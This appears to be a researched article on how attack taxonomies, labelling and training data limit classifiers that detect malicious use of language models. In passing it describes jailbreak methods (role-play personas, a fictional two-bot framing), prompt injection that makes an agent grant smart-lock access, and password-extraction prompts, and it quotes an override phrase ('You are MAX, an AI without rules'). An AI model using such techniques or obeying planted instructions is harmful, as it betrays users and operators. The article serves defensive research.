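# How attack taxonomies and training data limit classifiers that detect malicious AI use

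## How a misuse classifier is built and scored

A misuse classifier is a program that scores how likely a request, a conversation or an account is to serve a harmful purpose. Companies that offer large language models run classifiers alongside the model and act when a score is high. The harms vary widely. In a report on cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the AI company Anthropic (2026) listed cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

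Developers use classifiers alongside other safeguards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists monitoring, which includes classifiers, as one of five practices. The others are filtering a model's training data, training the model to behave safely, controlling who gets access, and testing before release. Developers add classifiers because a model trained to refuse can still comply when given a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make it break its rules. When Anthropic added its first generation of classifiers to a model, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.

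### From a policy to a decision

Building a misuse classifier starts with a policy, the written rules on which uses the company forbids or restricts. One of Anthropic's rules allows help with college chemistry homework but forbids help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The makers then draw categories from the policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) says a maker needs both a taxonomy, meaning the set of categories, and guidelines that say where the line falls inside each category. The guidelines matter because a category name like "criminal planning" does not settle whether a question about how burglars choose houses belongs in it.

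Anthropic published four categories for the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5. "Prohibited use" covers work such as writing ransomware. "High-risk dual use" covers work that security professionals do daily but attackers also do, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and "benign use" includes debugging and installing patches. The company aims to block the first two categories and allow benign use. It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous requests get through. The classifiers do not cover fraud that has no cyber element.

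The next step is to collect examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Google DeepMind researchers did this when building a cyber classifier for Gemini. They gathered short attack requests that security experts had selected and labelled, and added synthetic conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious over several turns. For benign examples, they used ordinary coding and chat traffic with personal details removed. They also included "hard negatives", harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Without hard negatives, a classifier could score well by flagging every mention of hacking.

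The team divided the examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for the final score, with no prompt in more than one. Some kinds of example, including very long prompts and jailbreaks, appeared only in the test set. During training, an algorithm adjusted the classifier's parameters to bring its scores closer to the labels. The team repeated this from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

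A trained classifier outputs a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on the validation set. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. The validation set held only ordinary traffic and short attacks, so the weight on hard negatives affected the later comparison of classifiers but not the threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule for Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. In most experiments, they set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a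 public collection of chatbot conversations.

A company decides separately what to do with a flagged request. It can block the request or pass it to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. Anthropic lets users of Opus 5 turn such switching off, in which case the conversation pauses. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes a similar arrangement for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, with GPT-5.2 as the fallback. OpenAI may also temporarily limit an account's access while it reviews the account's activity. How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends heavily on which response it chooses, since a slightly worse answer harms a user much less than a suspended account does.

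### Three designs

Most misuse classifiers follow one of three designs, and the designs differ in what goes in and what comes out.

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, which introduced the design, takes in a numbered list of categories with descriptions, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's replies. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The score is the probability of the first word. Inan and colleagues trained and tested it on 13,997 labelled prompts with responses, about half of them unsafe. Only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide and self-harm.

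Later guard models use far more data. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a dataset of 1.19 million examples, built partly from prompts that language models wrote for each category. Several models voted on the labels of unlabelled examples. The guard model can also label content "controversial" when its harm depends on the context. An operator can treat those cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

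The second design is a general language model that receives the policy at the moment of judging. *LPG* (2026) formally defines the inputs as some content and a list of written rules, and the outputs as a verdict and, if the verdict is "unsafe", the set of rules that the content violates. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) also output their reasoning. OpenAI contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy and have to infer it from labelled examples. A policy-reading model can follow a changed rule without retraining. However, it is slow and expensive, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate. The two designs overlap, since Llama Guard also accepts new categories in its input, but it was trained on one particular set.

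An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the lists of numbers the model computes at each of its layers as it processes a request. The probe turns them into a single score, without giving a category or a reason. Its great advantage is that it adds little computation, because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion per token.

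Companies often combine designs in a cascade, where a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and one that uses more checks only what the first flags. In Anthropic's production system, a probe monitors every exchange, and a guard model also checks those the probe scores highly. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Kramár and colleagues found that sending 8% of requests from their probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

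### Three meanings of "malicious"

All three designs need a definition of what they are looking for, and "malicious" can refer to three different things.

It can mean the harm sought. A user who asks for working ransomware is asking for something harmful, however politely.

It can mean the technique used to get past a model's rules. For example, a user might tell the model to play a character with no restrictions, then ask the character for a cake recipe. This role-play is a familiar jailbreak method, even though the request is harmless.

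Misuse can also be defined by the person's purpose. Two people may send identical requests for a program that tries a list of passwords against a company's login page, when only one of them has a contract to test that company's security.

A classifier trained on one of these targets will appear to make errors when tested on another. The cake request is safe if labeled by harm but unsafe if labeled by technique, so whoever builds a dataset has to choose. The Qwen Team put "jailbreak" in the same list as eight kinds of harmful content. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gave a single "malicious" label to harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden system information, and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to redirect a model, planted in material it processes. A single label is reasonable for someone who wants to stop every sort of attack, but the resulting score doesn't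 show which sort was detected.

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built a small guard model with separate outputs for 14 categories of harm, 11 jailbreak strategies, and an overall safe-or-unsafe verdict. At first, they designed it to classify a prompt as unsafe if it detected any jailbreak strategy. When they compared ways of combining the outputs, using the overall verdict and harm categories without the jailbreak output gave the best average result on their benchmarks. A language model had produced the jailbreak labels, so weak labels may partly explain this result. Recognising the jailbreak strategy may also add little once a classifier recognises the harm, at least when the benchmark's labels record harm.

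Purpose is harder to judge, because it is a fact about a person and the classifier usually has only text. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to write one sentence on what the user was trying to achieve, then label the prompt as harmful or safe. Training on these written intents improved their classifiers. But the annotators also had only the prompt, so they could record only the most plausible purpose. Anthropic says that whether high-risk security work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation, and a prompt rarely proves either. Requests like these, which both legitimate users and attackers have reason to make, are called dual-use.

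### Measuring the errors

Once developers have decided what the classifier should detect, they can measure its errors. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of malicious cases that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious. The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

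Both depend on which benign and malicious cases the tester chose, as the results of Kramár and colleagues show, so neither is a fixed property of a classifier. The miss rate in this table is 100% minus recall.

| Classifier | False positives, ordinary requests | False positives, hard negatives | Misses, short attacks | Misses, multi-turn attacks | Misses, attacks in long prompts | Misses, attacks rewritten as stories |
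|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detection prompt | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| The team's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 42.5% |

The selected probe's recall is 91% on short attacks and 58% on the same kind of attack inside a story. Its false positive rate on hard negatives is almost ten times its rate on ordinary requests. A company that published only the best recall and the best false positive rate would mislead readers, even though both figures would be accurate.

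Researchers often prefer a measure that avoids choosing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a random malicious case scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing classifiers and can badly flatter one that has to run with few false alarms. Take a classifier that scores 1% of benign requests above every malicious request and the other 99% below. Its AUC is 0.99. Yet any threshold low enough to catch a single malicious request also flags that 1% of benign traffic, and a company that can accept only 0.1% will catch nothing. (The AUC also depends on the test data: Fomin measured 0.996 on data from familiar sources and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was absent from training.)

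### What a low base rate does to precision

Suppose that 1,000,000 conversations include 100 malicious ones. A classifier with 90% recall flags 90 of the 100. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 benign conversations. The 90 true flags sit among roughly 10,000 false ones, and precision is about 0.9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 false flags and raises precision to about 8%. In general:

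precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one benign conversation in 11,000. All the classifiers in the table have much higher false positive rates. At this base rate, the selected probe would have a precision of about 1.3% and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash about 3%, based on their figures for ordinary requests and short attacks.

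The figure of 100 in a million is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true rate for a given service, since counting malicious conversations requires detecting them. A system that refuses 0.05% of traffic, as Anthropic's did in its silent trial, refuses 500 conversations in a million. If 100 of the million were malicious, the system's precision would be only 20% even if it caught every one.

Benchmarks, the fixed public datasets that researchers use to compare classifiers, contain a much larger share of malicious prompts than live traffic does. Fomin's collection of 105,000 prompts, for example, is 47% malicious. On a benchmark that is half malicious, the classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 98.9%, and its improved version, with a 0.1% rate, has a precision of 99.9%. The improvement removes nine in ten false alarms from live traffic but raises benchmark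 precision by only one percentage point. Many guard-model papers report F1, a kind of average of precision and recall, which rises even less, from 0.942 to 0.947.

Small test sets also make false positive rates hard to measure. On 1,000 benign examples, a classifier with an actual false positive rate of 0.1% will produce about one false alarm on average. A classifier with three times that rate will still produce none about one time in twenty. Testing whether a classifier is fit for live traffic therefore requires a very large sample of ordinary requests, which public benchmarks seldom contain.

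### Errors that come before training

Raising the threshold for flagging misuse reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Neither change can correct a wrong category or add examples that nobody collected, and those two problems cause some of the largest differences in these studies.

A classifier's score depends partly on the policy behind a benchmark's labels. On a moderation benchmark from OpenAI, the Qwen Team's largest model scored an F1 of 68.8 out of 100 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On another benchmark, Aegis, the same model did better in strict mode, scoring 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode. The two benchmarks define unsafe content differently, so no single setting could match both.

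Training data can matter even more. Kramár and colleagues trained one type of probe only on short prompts, and it missed 88% of attacks placed inside very long ones. When they added long prompts to the training data, the same type of probe missed 1.3%. Better design can also make up for a gap in the data, if developers know about the gap and test for it. The probe they selected missed only 3% without any long training examples. The mix of examples has a subtler effect. When the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples in training, their model labeled as safe some borderline prompts that it had previously labeled unsafe.

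Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that most of the people affected would be legitimate users. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow benign uses, generated new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often. That figure covers false alarms and is little evidence of how many attacks the classifier misses. Flawed categories can also hide misses, because if a type of attack has no category, nobody labels examples of it and the test set does not count it as missed.

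Much of the published research focuses on the later stages of building a classifier, such as designing better architectures and cascades that use less compute. It remains an open question how much of a classifier's error comes from choices its makers make before training, when they define the categories and collect the data.

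## How category definitions decide what is detected

Every label in a training set depends on how someone defined the categories. Take this request: "Write an email from our payroll department asking staff to confirm their bank details. It's for our phishing awareness test." (Phishing is fraud through messages that impersonate someone the victim trusts.) The same text gets different labels depending on whether the taxonomy sorts requests by harm, technique or purpose:

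| Taxonomy | What the labeller asks | Category | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-based | What could someone do with the answer? | Fraud | Unsafe |
| Technique-based | Does the wording try to get around the model's rules? | None | Safe |
| Purpose-based | What is the user trying to achieve? | Security training, if the user is honest | Safe, or undecided |

None of the three labellers has made a mistake. If the user adds "You are MAX, an AI without rules", the technique label changes to unsafe and the other two stay the same. If the user deletes the sentence about the awareness test, only the purpose label is likely to change.

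Pooling datasets that follow different taxonomies can give the same request conflicting labels. Suppose the training data contains three copies of a request, labeled "safe", "unsafe" and "undecided", and the team counts "undecided" as safe. A classifier trained to match these labels will learn to score the request near one third, because one of the three copies is labeled unsafe. With a threshold of 0.5, it will miss every request of this kind, and adding more data with the same conflict won't help.

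A team that uses only one kind of taxonomy can still miss malicious use because of how it defines the categories. A category can be missing, two can overlap, one can group unlike things, or the categories can be so narrow that some have very few examples.

### Missing categories

When a type of attack has no category, examples of it can end up among the safe examples in the training data, and the classifier then learns to let such attacks through.

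Fomin tested several detectors on the same prompts and broke down the results by type of attack. Llama Guard 3 is a later version of the guard model that Inan and colleagues introduced, and its categories are based on harm. PromptGuard 2, also from Meta, is a small text classifier built to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. The "judge" is Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, instructed to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The last column shows results for an activation probe that Fomin trained and then tested on datasets not used in its training.

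| Type of attack | Llama Guard 3 | PromptGuard 2 | Llama 3.1 as judge | Fomin's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 97.4% | 36.7% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 48.5% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Injections in emails, code and tables | 27.4% | 37.3% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Injections in tool responses | not testable | not testable | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Extraction of hidden information | 15.2% | 100.0% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
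| False positives on benign prompts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard 3 detects almost all plainly harmful requests but fewer than a third of jailbreaks. Some of the jailbreaks it passes are misses under any taxonomy. In one, the user invents two bots and has one ask the other how to make botulinum toxin, so the request is still harmful despite the fictional framing. The extraction examples, by contrast, try to get a model to reveal an invented password. Revealing it harms no one, so a harm-based classifier that passes these examples is arguably correct.

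PromptGuard 2 has the opposite weakness. It detects tricks, so it has little to detect in a blunt request for illegal firearms, which uses none. The weakness is more extreme in ProtectAI Guard v2, another detector trained on prompt-injection data. In Fomin's tests, it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the plainly harmful requests.

PromptGuard's perfect score on extraction may be misleading. All the extraction examples contain the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), which gives the password and forbids revealing it. PromptGuard receives that text along with the user's message, so it could score 100% by reacting to the system prompt alone. Two other text classifiers that Fomin tested also scored 100% on extraction.

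Detectors differ in what they catch partly because they accept different inputs. PromptGuard 2 takes plain text in chunks of 512 tokens and keeps the highest chunk score, so it never processes a longer attack as a whole. Llama Guard 3 takes alternating user and assistant turns, with no place for a tool's response. Neither accepts tool schemas, the structured descriptions of the tools a model can call, so Fomin could not test them on injections in tool responses. Adding a category for such attacks to either system's policy would have no effect until its developers changed the input format.

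The probe and PromptGuard 2 also use different thresholds. PromptGuard 2 wrongly flags only 0.4% of benign prompts. When Fomin set the probe's threshold to match that rate, its detection of jailbreaks fell to 20.4%, compared with 48.5% for PromptGuard 2.

The detectors in the table differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the categories. Another of Fomin's experiments better isolates it by changing only the instructions, without retraining the model. On a set of 10,054 benign prompts and prompt injections, the judge caught 11.0% of the injections with the basic instruction and 23.5% with one that named this type of attack. The false positive rate fell from 1.4% to 0.5%. A version with three worked examples caught 46.0% of the injections, with a false positive rate of 3.5%.

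For a trained classifier, the closest equivalent is to remove a whole category from the training data. Fomin's probe caught 71.1% of plainly harmful requests when only the dataset under test was missing from training, and 44.6% when both datasets of harmful requests were missing. Removing the whole jailbreak category lowered accuracy on jailbreaks only from 70.8% to 69.8%. But the probe had probably still seen plenty of jailbreaks, because Fomin's collection also includes datasets that mix jailbreaks with other attacks, and these were not part of the removed category. The result is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can learn to recognise jailbreaks from other kinds of attack.

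### Uneven coverage of a written policy

A classifier's categories also have to match the policy an operator wants to enforce. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services against real policies. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including social media rules, professional standards for lawyers and the EU's data protection law, GDPR. They used GPT-4o to help extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules. They then used language models with weak safety training to generate examples that broke each rule, and a second prompt to turn these into safe examples on the same topics. The test is hard because a classifier can't tell safe examples from unsafe ones by topic alone.

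Performance varied widely between categories. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all the models was 71.5 out of 100 for hate speech and 27.3 for identity misrepresentation. Kang and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that developers underrepresented some risks. That is plausible, but the text of a message also reveals less about identity misrepresentation. A slur appears in the message itself, while judging whether someone is misrepresenting their identity requires knowing who they are.

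Some systems missed entire domains. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and OpenAI's text moderation service had a recall of 0% on violations in finance, where IBM's Granite Guardian 3B reached 86%. A weak detector would normally catch some violations by luck, so a recall of zero suggests that these services were not built to look for money laundering or insider trading.

Developers add categories over time, and successive versions of Llama Guard show the effect. On Instagram's rules, average F1 rose from 29.4 for the first version to 60.5 for the fourth. F1 for misinformation rose from 4.5 to 69.2, and for cybersecurity from 47.2 to 79.7. The score for hate speech, which earlier versions already handled well, peaked at 77.7 in the third version and fell to 73.4 in the fourth. Kang and colleagues conclude that newer versions cover more risks but do not reliably improve on common ones.

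Kang and colleagues' results for other domains complicate the first half of that conclusion. Between Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, recall fell from 60.2% to 3.4% on GDPR violations and from 53.4% to 3.8% on violations of the EU's AI Act. They chose Instagram partly because its categories align with those of Meta, which owns Instagram and makes Llama Guard. The newer model covers more of Meta's policy but much less of these two laws, so a claim of "broader coverage" is informative only if it specifies the policy.

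Kang and colleagues also found that precision was higher than recall. In the social media domain, precision averaged 70.1% and recall 47.9%. They call this a conservative bias, meaning that the models miss more attacks in exchange for fewer false alarms. Categories missing from a taxonomy would produce a similar pattern, because an attack that fits no category adds a miss but not a false alarm.

But "conservative" may be too generous. About half of the examples in the dataset are safe. Imagine a single classifier with those average figures and a test set of 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe examples. It would flag 479 of the unsafe ones, and for 70.1% of all flags to be correct, it would also have to flag about 204 of the safe ones. A classifier that misses half of the violations and flags a fifth of the harmless examples isn't avoiding false alarms very well. It seems to be drawing the line in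 a different place from the policy. (This calculation treats averages over many models as if they described one, so it is only rough, and the safe examples are much harder than ordinary traffic.)

### Overlapping categories

Many requests belong in more than one category. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 32,460 conversations, each of which could have several labels. Of the 16,423 unsafe conversations, 5,776 (35%) had at least two.

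In one example, a user asks an AI agent to look up a doctor's appointment in a calendar. Someone has planted an instruction in the appointment's description to give another person permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent follows it. Annotators labelled this as a violation of agent safety, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour, and none of these labels is clearly wrong.

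Overlap does little harm if the classifier gives only a yes-or-no verdict, since each of the three labels leads to "unsafe". It causes misses when a system treats categories separately. For example, suppose the scores must add up to 1, and a classifier gives the smart lock conversation 0.45 for agent safety, 0.45 for cyberattack and 0.10 for safe. The two unsafe categories total 0.90, but an operator who acts only when a single category scores above 0.5 will miss the conversation.

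Overlap between categories can also corrupt the training data. Mo and colleagues built RouteGuard, which routes each conversation to one or more of five small "expert" classifiers. They trained each expert to answer "none" when a conversation contained only violations from other experts' domains. This works if the labels are complete. If the annotators had been allowed to give the smart lock conversation only one label and had chosen agent safety, it would have become a "none" example for the cyber expert, which would have learned to ignore people taking over other people's locks.

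Malicious use can also go undetected when it falls between two teams' categories. For example, Anthropic's cyber classifiers exclude fraud that has no cyber element, so somebody has to decide whether a phishing email has one. If the cyber team treats phishing as fraud and the fraud team treats it as cyber, neither may catch it, even if both meet their own targets.

Allowing an example to have several labels solves the labelling problem, but the operator still needs a rule for what to do when its categories require different responses. Merging the categories is simpler, though the cases in the merged category may have less in common. Mo and colleagues merged hate speech and discrimination because the two so often appeared together.

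### Categories that mix unlike things

A category that is clear to the people who wrote it can still group together requests that look very different to a classifier. The classifier then tends to learn the form most common in the training data, and the category's average detection rate doesn't show how badly it does on the others.

Fomin's category of plainly harmful requests combines two public datasets. AdvBench consists of direct requests, while HarmBench also includes requests that come with a passage of context. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. The combined rate of about 70% is far from the rate for either dataset. The kind of request may not explain the whole difference, since datasets also differ in formatting and style, which Fomin believes contributes a good deal.

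Kang and colleagues' results show how much grouping can matter for cyber misuse. They tested cybersecurity, which covers malware, phishing and attacks on systems, separately from code generation, which covers insecure programming patterns and biased software. Llama Guard 3 8B had a recall of 69.8% on the first domain and 7.5% on the second. If they had combined equal numbers of examples from both into one "malicious code" category, they would have reported a recall of about 39%. A developer who saw that figure might have concluded that the model was mediocre across the whole category and collected more examples of malware, which it already detected fairly well.

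One remedy is to train separate classifiers for dissimilar categories. In Mo and colleagues' tests, a small model trained only on agent safety scored an F1 of 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a model of the same size trained on all the categories. Specialisation probably helps there because judging agent safety often means deciding whether an agent had permission to do something, which has little to do with recognising hate speech. The specialist for physical harm also beat the general model, scoring 78.6 against 73.1, but the one for non-violent misconduct did slightly worse.

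The benefit almost disappeared in the full system, where RouteGuard's best version averaged 71.0 across the 15 categories and the best single model averaged 70.5. Specialised classifiers can substantially improve results for a particular category, but on this evidence they don't replace the need to define the categories well.

### Categories with too few examples

Splitting a broad category into narrow ones avoids mixing different harms, but leaves fewer examples in each category. Among the examples with only one label, Mo and colleagues' benchmark has 2,259 for hate speech, discrimination or harassment, 154 for terrorism and organised crime, 132 for a mental health crisis, and 70 for child abuse. Conversations with several labels provide more examples of each, but the imbalance is large, and some of the smallest categories concern the most serious harms.

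A classifier that has seen only a few dozen examples of a category will probably learn their particular wording. Its developers will also struggle to measure how well it works. If they set aside a fifth of the 70 child abuse examples for testing, and the classifier catches 11 of those 14, its measured recall is 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 92%. The classifier might be good, or it might miss nearly half of all cases. Catching one more example would raise measured recall by seven percentage points, but could easily be luck.

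The usual summary scores handle rare categories badly. An average that counts every example equally hardly changes when the classifier fails completely on a rare category. Giving each category equal weight makes that failure more visible, but it also gives 14 noisy test examples as much influence as several hundred reliable ones. Reporting the number of test examples beside each category's score is more informative than either average.

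Fine-grained categories are still useful for finding faults. Kang and colleagues' benchmark groups specific rules under broad risk categories, so a developer can see which rule a model fails to enforce. But the benchmark has over 1,000 rules and a little over 100,000 examples, so each rule has only about 100 examples on average, and half of those are safe. A developer can keep the detailed labels as a record and train the classifier on the broad categories, which have enough data.

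### Merging the categories of nine datasets

Developers who need more examples often combine existing datasets, and then have to reconcile their taxonomies. Mo and colleagues took samples from nine datasets, ranging from 9,219 conversations in Aegis 2.0, a general safety dataset, to 632 in R-Judge, which covers AI agents. They first combined categories with similar meanings, such as "violence and physical harm" from one dataset and "violence, aiding and abetting" from another. This left 19 categories, which they reduced to 15 by merging those that often occurred together.

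Mo and colleagues found that automatically converting the old labels, by moving everything in an old category into the matching new one, introduced mismatches and noise. For example, helping someone commit a crime can count as "aiding and abetting" even if no one is physically hurt, so a direct conversion would put some non-violent crimes under physical harm. Two of the datasets, which together contained 7,634 of the conversations, had only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so there was no category to convert. Where the old labels allowed only one category per example, conversion also can't identify examples that belong in two of the new ones.

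The old "safe" labels are the most likely to cause misses. "Safe" means only that an example fits none of its dataset's categories. If the dataset's makers never considered copyright violations, its safe examples may include some. Converting the labels directly would then train the new classifier to treat copyright violations as safe.

Mo and colleagues therefore relabelled every conversation. Three language models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) independently classified each conversation as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, identified which of the 15 categories it violated. All three agreed on both questions for 20,133 conversations, and their shared answer became the label. Human annotators labelled the other 12,327 (38%), using strict definitions and standard examples of each category.

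The number of conversations that needed a human shows how much judgement a new taxonomy requires, even when its categories are defined. Models alone supplied the other 62% of the labels in what Mo and colleagues describe as a human-annotated benchmark. Those labels rest on agreement among three models, which can occur because the answer is obvious or because the models make the same mistake.

On this benchmark, existing guard models were poor at assigning categories from a taxonomy that wasn't their own. Qwen3Guard-8B, the largest of the Qwen Team's guard models, scored an F1 of 80.2 at telling safe from unsafe, but averaged only 26.6 at naming the right categories. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 69.9 and 3.9. Further training on the new labels raised the category scores to 70.5 and 68.8, respectively. The models were evidently capable of making most of these distinctions but had lacked examples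 labeled with the new categories.

Even with a shared taxonomy, the retrained Qwen3Guard-8B did poorly on the two of the nine datasets that Mo and colleagues had kept out of training. It scored only 36.9 at telling safe from unsafe and 19.2 on categories. Because the relabelling had given all nine datasets the same definitions, the remaining drop must have come largely from differences in the conversations.

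### The precedent from intrusion detection

Security researchers ran into several of these problems in the late 1990s with intrusion detection systems, which monitor a computer or network for signs of an attack. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated such systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its taxonomy had four main categories, based on the attacker's goal: denial of service (making a machine or service unusable), gaining access to a machine from outside, turning an ordinary user account into an administrator's, and probing a network for information.

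In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that these categories described attacks from the attacker's side and were of little use for understanding detection. His main example was denial-of-service attacks, which share a goal but have "almost nothing in common" from a detector's side. Ping of Death and Teardrop use malformed packets (the small units in which networks carry data), so a detector has to examine how each packet is built. Smurf and UDPStorm flood a network, and a detector can find them by counting packets. A SYN flood abuses the procedure for opening connections, so a detector has to track the state of those connections. A system that only counts packets will catch some denial-of-service attacks and miss others, and readers can't tell why from its score for the category.

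McHugh suggested several alternatives, including grouping attacks by the layer of network software that they exploit. A developer can then tell from an attack's group what a detector must be able to observe.

Four years later, Killourhy, Maxion and Tan (2004) tested a similar idea in *A defense-centric taxonomy based on attack manifestations*. They recorded how each of 25 attacks showed up as an anomaly in the data that a detector monitors, and grouped the attacks by those traces. They then checked how well the groups predicted which attacks an actual intrusion detection system would catch. Their taxonomy predicted this better than Lincoln Laboratory's did. A defender who knows that a detector catches one attack in such a group has some reason to expect it to catch the others. McHugh's critique included no experiment, so this result adds experimental support for his argument, although 25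 attacks is a small sample.

The same approach could work for misuse classifiers, with requests grouped by how they appear in the input, for instance as an open request, a request inside a story, a plan spread over several messages, or an instruction buried in a document. The cyber probe that Kramár and colleagues selected did far worse on attacks rewritten as stories than on short ones, and a single "cyber" category would hide that difference. Such groups can't replace categories of harm, because a policy still has to specify what it forbids, but an example can have one label for its form and another for its harm.

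McHugh's second complaint was about the mix of attacks. The 1998 data contained 114 attacks that turned a user into an administrator, 34 that gained access from outside, 99 denial-of-service attacks and 64 probes. In real networks, probes were by far the most common, so the mix distorts any overall detection rate. A detector that catches 90% of probes and 20% of everything else would catch 34% of the attacks in the 1998 data, but 83% on a network where nine in ten attacks were probes. Both rates are correct, but McHugh noted that DARPA wanted a single figure for comparing systems. A misuse classifier's overall score likewise depends on how many examples of each category the benchmark includes.

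Better grouping would not solve every problem McHugh identified. Probing is also a normal part of network traffic, since computers query each other to find available services. A detector can observe the query but not the reason for it, which may become clear only if an attack follows. If the evaluators had counted probing as an attack only above a certain rate, the test would have treated all slower probing as harmless, and a detector that missed a slow attacker would not have been marked wrong.

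## Requests that attackers and defenders both make

Many requests to language models could come from either an attacker or a defender, just as a slow probe of a network looks the same whether an intruder or an administrator runs it. On the first day of a job, a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, might ask for a script that lists every account with administrator rights on a Windows network. A thief who has just got into the network might send the same request in the same words.

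When an attacker and a defender send identically worded requests, a classifier that receives only the text has to give both the same score, so it can flag both or neither. More training data or a larger model won't help.

### The limit on inferring intent from text

Suppose 100 people send the same request and 5 of them are malicious. Blocking it stops 5 attackers and 95 defenders, and allowing it helps all 100. Any text classifier can learn at most that the chance of malice is 5%, and the operator still has to choose one response for everybody.

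Statisticians call the error that remains even with a perfect classifier the Bayes error. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives the standard definition, for inputs x and classes c:

Bayes error = average over all inputs x of [1 − the highest P(c | x)]

The request above is benign 95% of the time, so the Bayes error is 5%. A classifier reaches this minimum by allowing every such request, so it catches no attackers. This formula gives equal weight to a missed attack and a false alarm. An operator who thinks a missed attack is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm should block the request, which will wrongly block 95 of every 100 people who send it.

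The same limit caps recall. If 40% of the malicious requests on a service were worded identically to requests from defenders, a classifier that allowed all of those defenders' requests could catch at most 60% of the malicious ones. The operator can't measure the real share because it can't observe what users intended.

Attackers and defenders often word their requests differently, and a long conversation contains more clues than one message. A tester might paste in the list of systems that the contract covers, while a thief might later ask how to sell stolen data. The overlap between the two groups' requests therefore usually limits a classifier less when it reads a whole conversation than when it reads a single sentence. But attackers can learn which wording gets past the classifier and copy it, which makes their text more like defenders' text again.

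### Adding evidence about the sender

Evidence from outside the text can separate people who send the same words. The rule for combining it with what the operator already knows is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that a sender is malicious, divided by the chance that they are not, before the new evidence is considered. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence occurs among attackers as among defenders.

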